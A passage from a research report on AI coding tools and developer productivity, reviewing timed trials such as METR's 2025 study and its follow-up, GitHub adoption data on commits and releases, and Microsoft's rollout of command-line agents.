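The number of tools rises by 167%, but their total value rises by only 46%, from 220 hours to 322. The average value per tool falls from 73 hours to 40. The five extra tools average about 20 hours, and each must be worth less than the 40 hours it would once have taken to build, or the person would have built it before. The person still gains a lot, since the benefit after subtracting building time rises from 100 hours to 242.

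The average falls here because all ten tools are the same size. Suppose there is also an idea that would once have taken 200 hours to build and is worth 150. The person was right to reject it then, but it is worth building if it takes 50 hours, and it is more valuable than any of the ten tools. In general, a project that becomes worthwhile only when building gets faster must be worth less than the time it would once have taken, but it can be worth as much as, or more than, the projects people were already building.

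The example also assumes that the person knows what each tool will be worth. Suppose instead that an idea has a 5% chance of being worth 300 hours and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is 15 hours, so it is worth trying if the tool takes 10 hours to build, but not if it takes 40. Someone who built twenty such tools at 10 hours each would spend 200 hours and end up, on average, with one tool worth 300 hours and nineteen unused ones. Many unused tools could therefore result from sensible choices. They could also mean that the person misjudged which ideas were good, or enjoyed building them.

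### Which predictions data can test

The 30% rise in releases on GitHub has at least two possible explanations. If slow steps limit AI to making the whole job 1.3 times as fast, and ε is 1, releases rise by 30% and hours stay the same. If the whole job becomes four times as fast but ε is only 0.19, releases also rise by 30%, but hours fall by about two thirds. Counts of commits and releases cannot distinguish these cases, but records of the hours people spend on their projects before and after adopting AI could, provided they cover planning, testing and publishing as well as coding.

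Researchers could test whether people's lists of projects grow by asking them to write down what they want to build before they get an AI assistant, then checking a year later which projects they finished and which were not on the original list. Existing evidence on which projects people choose is already relevant to this kind of task substitution. The prediction about value is harder to test. Researchers could compare how often people use tools of similar size built before and after building became easier, but the newer tools may also have more competition.

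Other parts of the argument rest on reasoning alone. The claim that every newly worthwhile project is worth less than its old cost assumes that people know the value of their ideas, have time for all the worthwhile ones and choose consistently. Nobody can observe the value of tools that people never built. An elasticity calculated after the fact only describes what happened, so to test the theory, researchers would have to estimate ε from one improvement in AI coding assistants and use it to predict how people respond to the next.

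## Timed experiments on whether developers finish sooner

The arguments about slow steps and limited lists of ideas both assume that AI makes coding faster. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning AI assistants to some developers or tasks and comparing how long the work takes. Random assignment should spread enthusiastic developers and easy tasks about evenly between the two groups, so a large difference in time probably comes from the tool. The first trials found that developers worked much faster with AI. A more realistic trial in 2025 found that they worked slower, and a follow-up ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

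### Early trials of autocomplete

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested Copilot in May and June 2022, just before its general release. They hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, and timed each one writing a toy web server in JavaScript that had to read a browser's request and return the right reply. The clock stopped when the code passed all twelve automatic tests, which the programmers could see. Faster programmers earned more, from $20 up to $160.

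Developers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The true reduction could plausibly be between 21% and 89%, a wide range because only 35 people in each group finished. The four slowest, who each needed more than five hours, all worked without Copilot, but the result held when the researchers left them out.

The exercise suited Copilot. Simple web servers are a common example in programming lessons, so Copilot had probably learned from many of them. The programmers didn't have to fit their code into a large existing program, and it only had to pass the twelve tests. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft. Other companies saw gains on set tasks too. *Dear Diary* (2024) describes a trial at ANZ Bank in which programmers with Copilot had an average productivity gain of 42%.

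*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023, with 4,867 developers in all doing their ordinary jobs. Each company gave a random group of developers access to Copilot before the rest. Developers who used it completed about 26% more pull requests a week, with a margin of error from roughly 6% to 46%. The results varied across the three trials, according to the version published in *Management Science*. Newer and more junior developers gained the most.

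The estimate is so imprecise partly because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. To estimate the effect on actual users, the researchers had to scale up the difference between the groups. If an offer raises a group's output by 5% and gets an extra fifth of the group to use the tool, the estimated effect on those users is 25%. This also scales up any part of the difference that is due to chance. Microsoft ended its trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot.

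Cui and colleagues counted finished work instead of timing it. Pull requests per week can rise because developers work longer hours or split the same work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues argue that splitting is less of a worry because the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company, but they could not hold the work itself constant. Peng and colleagues did hold it constant, but only by using an artificial task.

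### METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 developers doing real work on large open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits each. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had demanding reviewers. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

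Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because developers listed their tasks before the draw, they could not appear faster by splitting a task in two afterwards.

On tasks that allowed AI, the developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it would not help. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI, including for autocomplete. They submitted each change to the project as usual, made the revisions reviewers requested, and reported their total working time.

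The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues calculated this from the equation

log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation that remains. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means 19% longer. Including F corrects for unequal difficulty. In the raw averages, AI tasks took 34% longer, but going by the forecasts, the coin flips had happened to put slightly harder tasks in that group.

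The trial had only sixteen developers, and the interval became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues used a method that also accounts for chance in which developers were recruited. A later reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, put the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79% and concluded that the data were compatible with either a large speedup or a large slowdown. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI did not make these developers much faster on average, but weaker evidence that it made them slower.

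### Felt speed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they thought the cut had been 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%. METR also asked outside experts, and 34 economists predicted a 39% cut while 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

A developer who believes that tasks take 20% less time will expect to complete 25% more of them in the same hours. At the measured speed, they would complete 16% fewer. They would build less than they expected because they had not sped up.

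The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. They had much less evidence for judging how AI affected the time a task took, because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition.

Peng and colleagues' programmers made the opposite error, guessing that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. The programmers who had worked without Copilot, and had only watched a one-minute video about it, also guessed 35% on average. METR's developers barely changed their estimate after weeks of work with AI. In both trials, people may have reported what they already believed about the tool more than what they noticed while using it. Because the errors were in opposite directions, subtracting a standard amount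 from a developer's estimate would not correct it.

### Why the developers slowed down

The slowdown is odd because nobody had to use AI. Developers who realised that the tool was slowing them down could have stopped using it, and the two groups would then have taken about equally long. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, using screen recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between subgroups. They found evidence for five, including the developers' overconfidence, which may have kept them using the tool.

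Two more causes of the slowdown were the developers' familiarity with their tasks and their unwritten knowledge of the software. They slowed down more on kinds of task they had done before and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. AI could help a great deal with unfamiliar tasks. One developer who was new to Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when someone makes a commit, estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. The developers also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down and the models therefore lacked, such as which odd-looking line an older version of the software still needed.

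The other two are the complexity of the projects and the unreliability of the models. Developers reported that the models did worse in large, complicated projects, where they sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and starting again by hand. Three quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. In the recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's work and another 4% waiting for it to respond.

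The evidence was mixed or missing for ten possible causes. Some developers felt that being in a trial had led them to use AI too much, but those who used it as they normally do also seem to have slowed down. The tasks were shorter and better defined than usual, which might have helped either the AI or the developers. People who depend on AI may have declined to join. Developers chose the order of their tasks and could have left the AI ones for when they were tired. Waiting times may have mattered more for some developers than the average suggests. Using far more computing power per request might have made the AI more reliable.

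Developers may also have done more work on the AI tasks. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and longer code can do the same job. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown. Lower quality does not explain much of it either. Changes made with AI needed 15 minutes of revision after review, compared with 9 minutes for changes made without it, and that difference could also be due to chance.

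Some developers may have preferred the easier way of working. One said it "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Someone who builds in the evenings after work could still finish more software with a slower but less tiring method, if it keeps them going for another hour.

Lack of practice is the hardest of these causes to judge. Results did not improve over a developer's first 50 hours with Cursor. The only developer with more than 50 hours appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the skill takes a long time to learn. After publication, a second developer reported that they had already had more than 100 hours of experience during the study. Including that developer's tasks reduced the apparent speedup for developers with more than 50 hours to about zero.

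Becker and colleagues found evidence against the last six causes. Developers who used similar editors for both kinds of task still took 24% longer with AI. Few developers broke the rules, and most used AI when they could. Those who completed everything on their lists took 21% longer with AI. The models were current at the time. Timing the work from the recordings instead of the developers' reports gave a similar result, as did using other statistical methods. The subgroup comparisons, including those behind the five likely causes, are all too small to be conclusive.

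One participant described another limit in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The developer had left out important or daunting tasks, fearing that the coin flip would rule out AI, and large, open-ended new projects, which were hard to break into neat tasks. AI might have saved more time on this work. Random assignment still allowed a fair comparison within the listed tasks, but they didn't represent the developer's work as a whole. The participant could believe in a slowdown with the early models, found it much harder to believe with the newer ones, and thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later.

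The choir app from earlier sections is nearly the opposite of METR's setting. It is small and new, its author may never have written audio code, and no reviewer will reject it for style. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed gains from AI on such projects. For a solo developer, the trial is stronger evidence that their sense of speed may be unreliable than that AI will slow them down.

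### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (February 2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data did not reliably measure the effect of AI and that they would have to change their method.

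METR (2026) estimated that task time changed by −18% for the returning developers, with an interval from −38% to +9%, and by −4% for the new ones, with an interval from −15% to +9%. A negative number means less time, though METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. The table converts the results into minutes.

| Trial | Main tools | Minutes with AI, for a task that takes 100 without | Confidence interval |
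|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Autocomplete | 44 | 11 to 79 |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Chat and supervised agents | 119 | 102 to 139 |
| METR follow-up, returning developers | Agents of late 2025 | 82 | 62 to 109 |
| METR follow-up, new developers | Agents of late 2025 | 96 | 85 to 109 |

Both intervals from the follow-up include 100 minutes, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticises posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure is the larger of two uncertain estimates, and the researchers who ran the trial did not trust the trial.

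METR distrusted the results mainly because developers had become unwilling to give up AI. More of them refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put some off. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

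Withholding such tasks can hide most of a gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then cuts the total by 25%, from 20 hours to 15. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, a cut of only 8%. A coin flip cannot correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

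Some developers also failed to complete tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. Others said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had AI. Timing tasks also became difficult because developers often turned to unrelated work while an agent ran. If an agent runs for an hour and its developer gives it ten minutes of attention, recording the full hour makes AI look slow, while recording ten minutes leaves out the time lost switching back and forth.

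METR thinks its estimates are too low because some developers withheld tasks and others did not take part. It thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster. The two trials are also only roughly comparable, because the 19% slowdown was for all sixteen original developers and only ten of them returned.

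*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to estimate roughly how tasks and developers missing from the sample might change the result. AI cut task time by about 6% across the whole sample. The cut was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The largest cut for any one developer was about 25%. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the best cases in the data, and estimated a cut of about 20%.

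TFD uses values chosen to favour a large effect, including the one-hour threshold, and does not offer 20% as a best guess. Even so, 20% could still be too low. The developer who avoided submitting certain tasks believed that AI cut them from twenty hours to two. That would be a 90% reduction, far larger than any TFD could take from the tasks in the sample. But this is the developer's own impression, and the first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be. Data on the tasks that developers were willing to submit cannot show whether 20% is too low.

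### Comparing a newer model with an older one

A study can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot METR published in November 2026, Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same script, which gives an AI model additional training, run faster.

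Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The reported speed-up of 1.8 times (8 / 4.4) refers to the human time needed to reach a given result. It does not mean that the scripts ran 1.8 times faster or that participants would complete 1.8 times as many projects.

The design avoids several of the follow-up's problems. Participants cannot withhold tasks when everyone has the same one, and they have less reason to refuse to take part when both groups get a capable assistant. Counting active human time also helps when agents work while their user does something else.

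But everyone in the pilot used AI, so the result does not show how much faster either model makes people than working without it. If Opus 4.6 had doubled a person's speed on this task, Fable 5 would have multiplied it by about 3.6. If Opus 4.6 had halved it, a person with Fable 5 would still have been about 10% slower than one without AI. The second case is unlikely with models this capable, but the pilot does not rule it out. Multiplying 1.8 by a figure from METR's earlier trials would not give a reliable estimate either, because those trials had different people, tasks and models.

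The pilot shows that changing the model can make a large difference, at least on this kind of task. Estimates from the 2022 or early 2025 trials are therefore poor guides to how current tools affect coding speed. However, the task favoured AI, because anyone can check an improvement by running the script and reading the time.

### What a timed task leaves out

If coding takes 12 of the choir app's 40 evenings, Amdahl's law implies that the large differences between these trials would lead to only modest differences in the number of apps finished. Cutting coding time by 18% would let the developer finish 6% more apps in the same time, and the 55.8% cut that Peng and colleagues measured would let them finish 20% more. If coding took 19% longer, they would finish 5% fewer.

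METR's trials could not measure the work that fills the other 28 evenings. The tasks in the 2025 trial excluded design discussions and reviews of other people's changes, and they came from a list of work that somebody had already judged worth doing. A developer who is free to choose may not stick to such a list. If an agent makes it easy to add twelve colour themes to the choir app, the developer may spend the evening on those instead of the speed control, and the time saved per theme is a poor measure of how much the app has improved.

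Some developers in the follow-up told METR that when they used agents, they attempted different tasks that suited the AI. METR has since argued that AI's effects on the tasks people did before, on the new tasks they take up, and on the value of their work can differ substantially. A trial that fixes the tasks in advance can measure only how fast people do those tasks. Measuring value requires other methods, such as METR's survey of 349 technical workers about the worth of what they produce.

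The trials also stop timing at different points, all before a new product reaches a user. Peng and colleagues counted a task as finished when the code passed its tests, but code that passes can still be far from usable. According to METR's *Notes*, people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of coding problems from real projects. The 2025 trial set a higher standard, since developers also counted the time spent satisfying reviewers, but their changes went into established software that already had releases and users. None of these trials timed anything like the choir developer's last task, which is to get singers to install an app they have never heard of.

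## GitHub records of individual developers

A timed trial ends when the developer finishes the task, whereas GitHub records cover years of ordinary work, including releases, so researchers can check whether the extra code leads to more releases. But the developers in these records were not randomly assigned AI tools. People often try a new tool when they are starting a project, and they might have written more code that month anyway. The reliability of Demirer and colleagues' estimates of 180% more commits and 30% more releases depends on how well they accounted for this timing.

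### Finding a fair comparison

The researchers worked out when each developer adopted a tool from the traces the tool left. Someone who starts using Claude Code often adds a settings file called CLAUDE.md to the repository. Codex puts its name on the code changes it proposes, and GitHub's autonomous agent works through its own account. Microsoft supplied records for Copilot. The sample has about 14,000 people who started using autocomplete in 2022 and about 121,000 adoptions of agents in 2025, counting some people more than once.

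Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who had never adopted any of these tools and had been about as active exactly one year earlier. If someone adopted Claude Code on September 3, 2025, the partner had opened a pull request on September 3, 2024, after making a similar number of commits over the previous eleven weeks. Partners from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI privately, and the real non-users may have been less active in general.

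The researchers then divided each person's weekly activity by that person's own average before the adoption date. If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10, and the partner goes from 4 to 5, the adopter is at 250% of their earlier average and the partner at 125%, so the estimated effect is the difference, +125%. Before adoption, the two groups' activity had followed parallel trends.

The researchers followed developers for up to 30 weeks and prefer the average for weeks 21 to 30, because activity jumps at first while people experiment. Their analysis stops around the start of February 2026, so only people who adopted an agent by early September 2025 contribute to that average. The main results for agents therefore describe fairly early adopters.

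### From lines of code to releases

The gains shrink at almost every step towards a release.

| Weekly activity | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
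| Releases | +10% | +20% | No separate estimate | +30% |

The column for autonomous agents counts only the work the agents submitted, as a percentage of the developer's previous work. Their pull requests rose more than their commits, which makes sense because the agents are built to return pull requests.

The sums match the published cumulative figures of 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Nobody followed a single group of developers from no AI to all three kinds of tool. The autocomplete estimates come from people who subscribed in 2022, and the agent estimates from different people three years later. If the later group already had autocomplete, their starting level included its benefit, and the gains should be multiplied instead of added. Commits would then be up by about 230% but releases by only 33%, which would widen the gap between them.

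The count of a developer's releases can include releases that other people published. For each week, Demirer and colleagues took all the repositories to which the developer had committed in the past twelve weeks and counted how many had at least one release, no matter who on the project published it. A developer who fixes one bug in an audio library that releases a new version every week would have that library counted every week for the next three months.

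This definition can overstate or understate how much faster projects release software. Developers with supervised agents worked on 26% more repositories a week. If those extra repositories had releases as often as the others, the release count would rise by a similar percentage even if no project released sooner. But a project that went from weekly to daily releases would show no change, because the count includes each repository at most once a week.

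### What the elasticity of 0.25 rests on

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. They took the 228% rise in lines as the starting gain. They then looked for the elasticity and the value of θ, which measures how heavily each step depends on the material it receives, that best reproduced the other five results, keeping both values the same at every step. The best fit was an elasticity of about 0.25 and a θ of about 0.75.

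The table compares the measured gains with what their formula gives for those two values.

| | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Supervised agents, measured | Supervised agents, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Repositories | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

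The formula fits autocomplete well, though it has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match. For supervised agents, its predictions are far too low. Demirer and colleagues expected this because they treated agents as if they only wrote lines of code, although agents also help with files, commits and pull requests. The gap is consistent with their view that newer tools also make later steps easier.

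The elasticity estimate of 0.25 depends heavily on the 228% rise in lines of code, which is the least trustworthy of the figures. People who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI features, also changed 179% more lines, although that estimate is very imprecise. If the useful increase in lines from autocomplete was only 75%, an elasticity of 1 would fit the measured results nearly as well. With each step rising 0.7% for every 1% rise in the step before it, the later gains would be 48%, 32%, 21%, 14% and 10%. The GitHub data show that gains shrink on the way to a release, but they are weak evidence for the ceiling on output that an elasticity below 1 implies.

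### Who gains most

Less active developers had much larger percentage gains. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, 113% and 79% in the middle two quarters, and 62% in the most active quarter. The gains with autocomplete varied less, from 85% in the least active quarter to 21% in the most active.

The most active developers gained far more commits than the least active, despite a smaller percentage increase. The least active quarter of developers averaged about 0.4 commits a week before adoption, so a 217% rise takes each of them from about 21 commits a year to 66. The most active quarter averaged 20.7 a week, so a 62% rise adds almost 13 commits every week.

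The headline figures average each person's percentage change, so someone who rarely codes counts as much as someone who codes all day. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much more code everyone produced, though it reasonably describes how much a typical adopter's activity changed.

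The result for busy developers also depends on the method. As a check, Demirer and colleagues divided developers into tenths and measured the change in the actual number of commits before converting it to a percentage. By this method, the three most active tenths gained 36%, 25% and 12%, well below the 62% for the most active quarter. In the busiest tenth for each measure, lines of code fell 3% and releases fell 1%. These developers had almost no gain in code that could fail to reach a release, so the question for them is why the tools did so little for their output at any stage.

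### Would their activity have risen anyway?

Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two tools unrelated to AI, GitHub Pro and Docker. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run and, much like Claude Code, leaves a settings file in the repository. If either tool seemed to have the same effect as an agent, the method would be measuring developers' bursts of enthusiasm rather than the agent's effect.

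Developers' activity jumped after they started using GitHub Pro or Docker, but most of the increase faded within about five weeks. In weeks 21 to 30, commits were 14% higher for GitHub Pro subscribers, which could easily be chance, and 23% higher for Docker users. Even if the whole Docker increase is bias, subtracting it from the 109% increase for supervised agents leaves 86 percentage points, which is good evidence that agents raise the number of commits.

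The evidence on releases is much weaker. Docker users had 12% more releases, compared with 20% more for users of supervised agents. The difference is about 8%, with a margin of error from roughly −3% to +18%. Subtracting the full Docker increase probably removes too much, because Docker may itself help people publish software, and some people who adopted it in 2025 were presumably also using AI. Still, the 20% can't all be credited to AI with confidence, because users of Docker, which is not an AI tool, had an increase more than half as large.

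The gains from Docker also shrink closer to release, from 183% for lines of code to 23% for commits and 12% for releases, so a similar decline with AI doesn't by itself show that human bottlenecks limited the gains. The argument for bottlenecks depends on how much larger the early gains were with AI than with Docker.

Demirer and colleagues also compare their estimate of autocomplete's effect with company trials by Cui and colleagues, which gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers. They consider their 36% rise in commits consistent with the trials' 26%. But the 26% was for pull requests, and the GitHub estimate for pull requests is 11%. That is within the trials' wide margin of error, so the two results do not conflict, but they agree less closely than the comparison with commits suggests.

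### Code that GitHub's public records miss or inflate

The study covers only public repositories. According to Microsoft's internal data for November 2025, this method identified just 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, because the rest used it only in private repositories. Those it identified did 73% of their agent work in public, so the records cover their agent work fairly well. But these users may differ from the rest, who include company employees and anyone who, like the choir developer, might keep an unfinished app private.

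The sample also leaves out beginners. It includes only people who had made commits at least eleven weeks before adopting the tool. This rule removes accounts opened just to try an agent, and also people who could not have built software before AI, for whom any finished program is a gain.

Agents tend to write long-winded code, which inflates the counts of lines and files. Demirer and colleagues point out that verbosity does not affect counts of commits, pull requests or releases, and that gains shrink across those too. They also considered whether agents split the same work into more commits, which would make the drop in gains from lines to commits look smaller but exaggerate the drop from commits to releases, the comparison most people quote. They found that the number of lines per commit had not fallen. That rules out splitting only if the code is as concise as before, because an agent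 that used three times as many lines for the same feature and split them into three commits would leave the lines per commit unchanged.

### The people behind the release figure

The release estimate covers only people with at least one release in the eleven weeks before adoption, about 14,000 of the 121,000 agent adoptions. The commit estimate covers nearly everyone, so the 109% increase in commits and the 20% increase in releases are for different groups.

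Part of the gap between the increases in commits and releases may arise because they were measured in different groups of developers. People whose projects publish releases are probably more active than average, and active developers had smaller gains in commits. If those who publish releases resemble the most active quarter of developers, their 20% increase in releases should be compared with a 62% increase in commits. The gap would then be about three to one instead of more than five to one, which is still large.

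Leaving out people with no earlier releases could also hide some of the benefit, since an agent might help someone who has started six apps finally publish one.

### Releases rose with some tools but not others

The average for supervised agents hides large differences. The table includes people who adopted an autonomous agent, because most of them also used supervised agents. Their commit and pull request figures exclude what the autonomous agent submitted, but their release figures include its contribution, because a release cannot be divided between a person and an agent.

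| Tool adopted | People in the release estimate | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2,800 | +199% | +146% | +29% (17% to 41%) |
| Copilot's supervised agent | 964 | +43% | +21% | +1% (−15% to +17%) |
| Codex | 3,033 | +94% | +62% | 0% (−8% to +9%) |
| GitHub's autonomous agent | 7,335 | +83% | +67% | +38% |

The Copilot group is too small to rule out a useful gain. Codex users made nearly twice as many commits, but their releases are unlikely to have risen by more than about 9%. Yet people who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent made slightly fewer additional commits than Codex users and had 38% more releases.

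Differences between the people who chose each tool are a likelier explanation for this than the quality of the code the tools write. Developers assign GitHub's agent an item on a project's task list, which suits people who already maintain a project for others, whereas they start Codex from a separate website. Among adopters of GitHub's agent, 13% had a recent release, compared with 7% of Codex adopters. The search for Claude Code's settings file covered only repositories owned by people active on GitHub since before 2020, so the Claude Code group is unusual as well. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate differences between tools from differences between the people who adopt them.

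The GitHub records give better evidence that newer models matter. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits fell and then levelled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. These people had been using the tool for months, so gradual practice would not explain a sudden jump. Autocomplete users in 2022 had the same model throughout and showed no such rise.

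### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Company records can avoid some of these problems because the employer knows who used a tool. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company made Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI more widely available in early 2026. Developers run both agents by typing instructions in a text window. Most of the engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the study measures what the new agents added to existing AI help.

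The researchers studied engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5 and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before that week. To estimate what these adopters would have merged without the agents, the researchers divided engineers who had never used either agent into ten groups and found the combination of groups that best tracked the adopters' output over the previous 15 months. They projected that combination forward and compared it with what the adopters actually merged.

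Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than projected, with a margin of error from about 15% to 34%. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found a change of −1%, so the two groups had not been diverging before the agents arrived. The method still can't separate the effect of the agents from anything else that affected only the adopters in January, such as a big project that started that month.

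The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April. Given the margins of error, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no clear sign that the gain was fading. Four months is too short to show whether the gain lasts for years.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without it, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. This comparison removes differences between people, but the amount of coding an engineer does could also affect how often they use an agent. In a week full of meetings, an engineer writes little code and has little reason to open a coding agent. The researchers therefore treat the pattern as an association.

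In a survey of 609 people who had attended an internal event on the agents, some said they now did work they would once have skipped. One respondent had split a huge test project into five files, among the "larger changes that I never would have taken on in the past". Such a change adds a merged pull request and may make later work easier, but it doesn't immediately give users anything new. The study counts merged pull requests, not releases or finished products, so it cannot show how much of the 24% reached anyone outside the team. Its three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and they say this may have influenced their choices.

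### Studies with smaller or shorter gains

Daniotti et al. found a much smaller effect in *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026). They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python code. Their human-written examples were mainly functions (self-contained blocks of code) from 2018, before capable AI existed. To get AI-written examples that did the same jobs, they had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. They then ran the program on more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers from 2019 to 2024.

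By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of American developers' new Python functions. Comparing the same developers over time, Daniotti et al. estimated that going from no AI use to that level raised commits by 3.6%. The gain came entirely from experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Newer developers had no significant gain, even though they used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

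Errors in recognising AI code explain the small effect better than the low share of AI code does. Even if the relationship continued up to a 100% share, commits would rise by only about 13%, far below the 36% that Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete in the same period. But if the program often misjudges how much AI someone uses, heavy and light users get mixed together and the difference between them shrinks. Daniotti et al. found that their estimate rose substantially when they corrected for this. The matched comparison on GitHub probably overstates the effect, as the Docker result suggests, so the true effect of the early tools may lie between the two estimates.

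*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, commits and lines of code rose at first, but the gain was shrinking by the second month and had disappeared by the third. The code also became more complex in the long run, which could slow later work. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) separated projects that had already used AI tools from those that had not. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also include it among the studies in which early gains faded.

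A project can return to its old pace while its developers stay more productive. Suppose someone uses Cursor to finish the choir app's player in a month, then starts a second app. Activity in the first repository drops, so a study of repositories would show a gain that faded, while a study that followed the person would show continued work. The rise in the number of repositories that developers work on fits this explanation. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also suggest that Cursor in 2024 and 2025 was an older kind of tool, and that a project's average falls as adoption spreads from its keenest members to the rest. The short bursts of activity after people took up GitHub Pro and Docker suggest another possibility, that some projects adopted Cursor during a busy spell that would have ended anyway.

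In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agents. In the repositories with agents, coding effort stayed about the same, but pull request descriptions became 77% longer and developers did somewhat more testing. Better descriptions and tests could make software easier to review and maintain without increasing the number of releases. But agents can write long descriptions in seconds, so length alone is weak evidence that developers took more care.

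Reviews also became faster, less detailed and more lenient. In a simple before-and-after study, this would have looked like an effect of the agents, but Awan found the same change in repositories without them. Results that favor AI need a comparison group just as much.

### Tools, people or measures

The table sets out the main results side by side.

| Study | People or projects | Tools | Result |
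|---|---|---|---|
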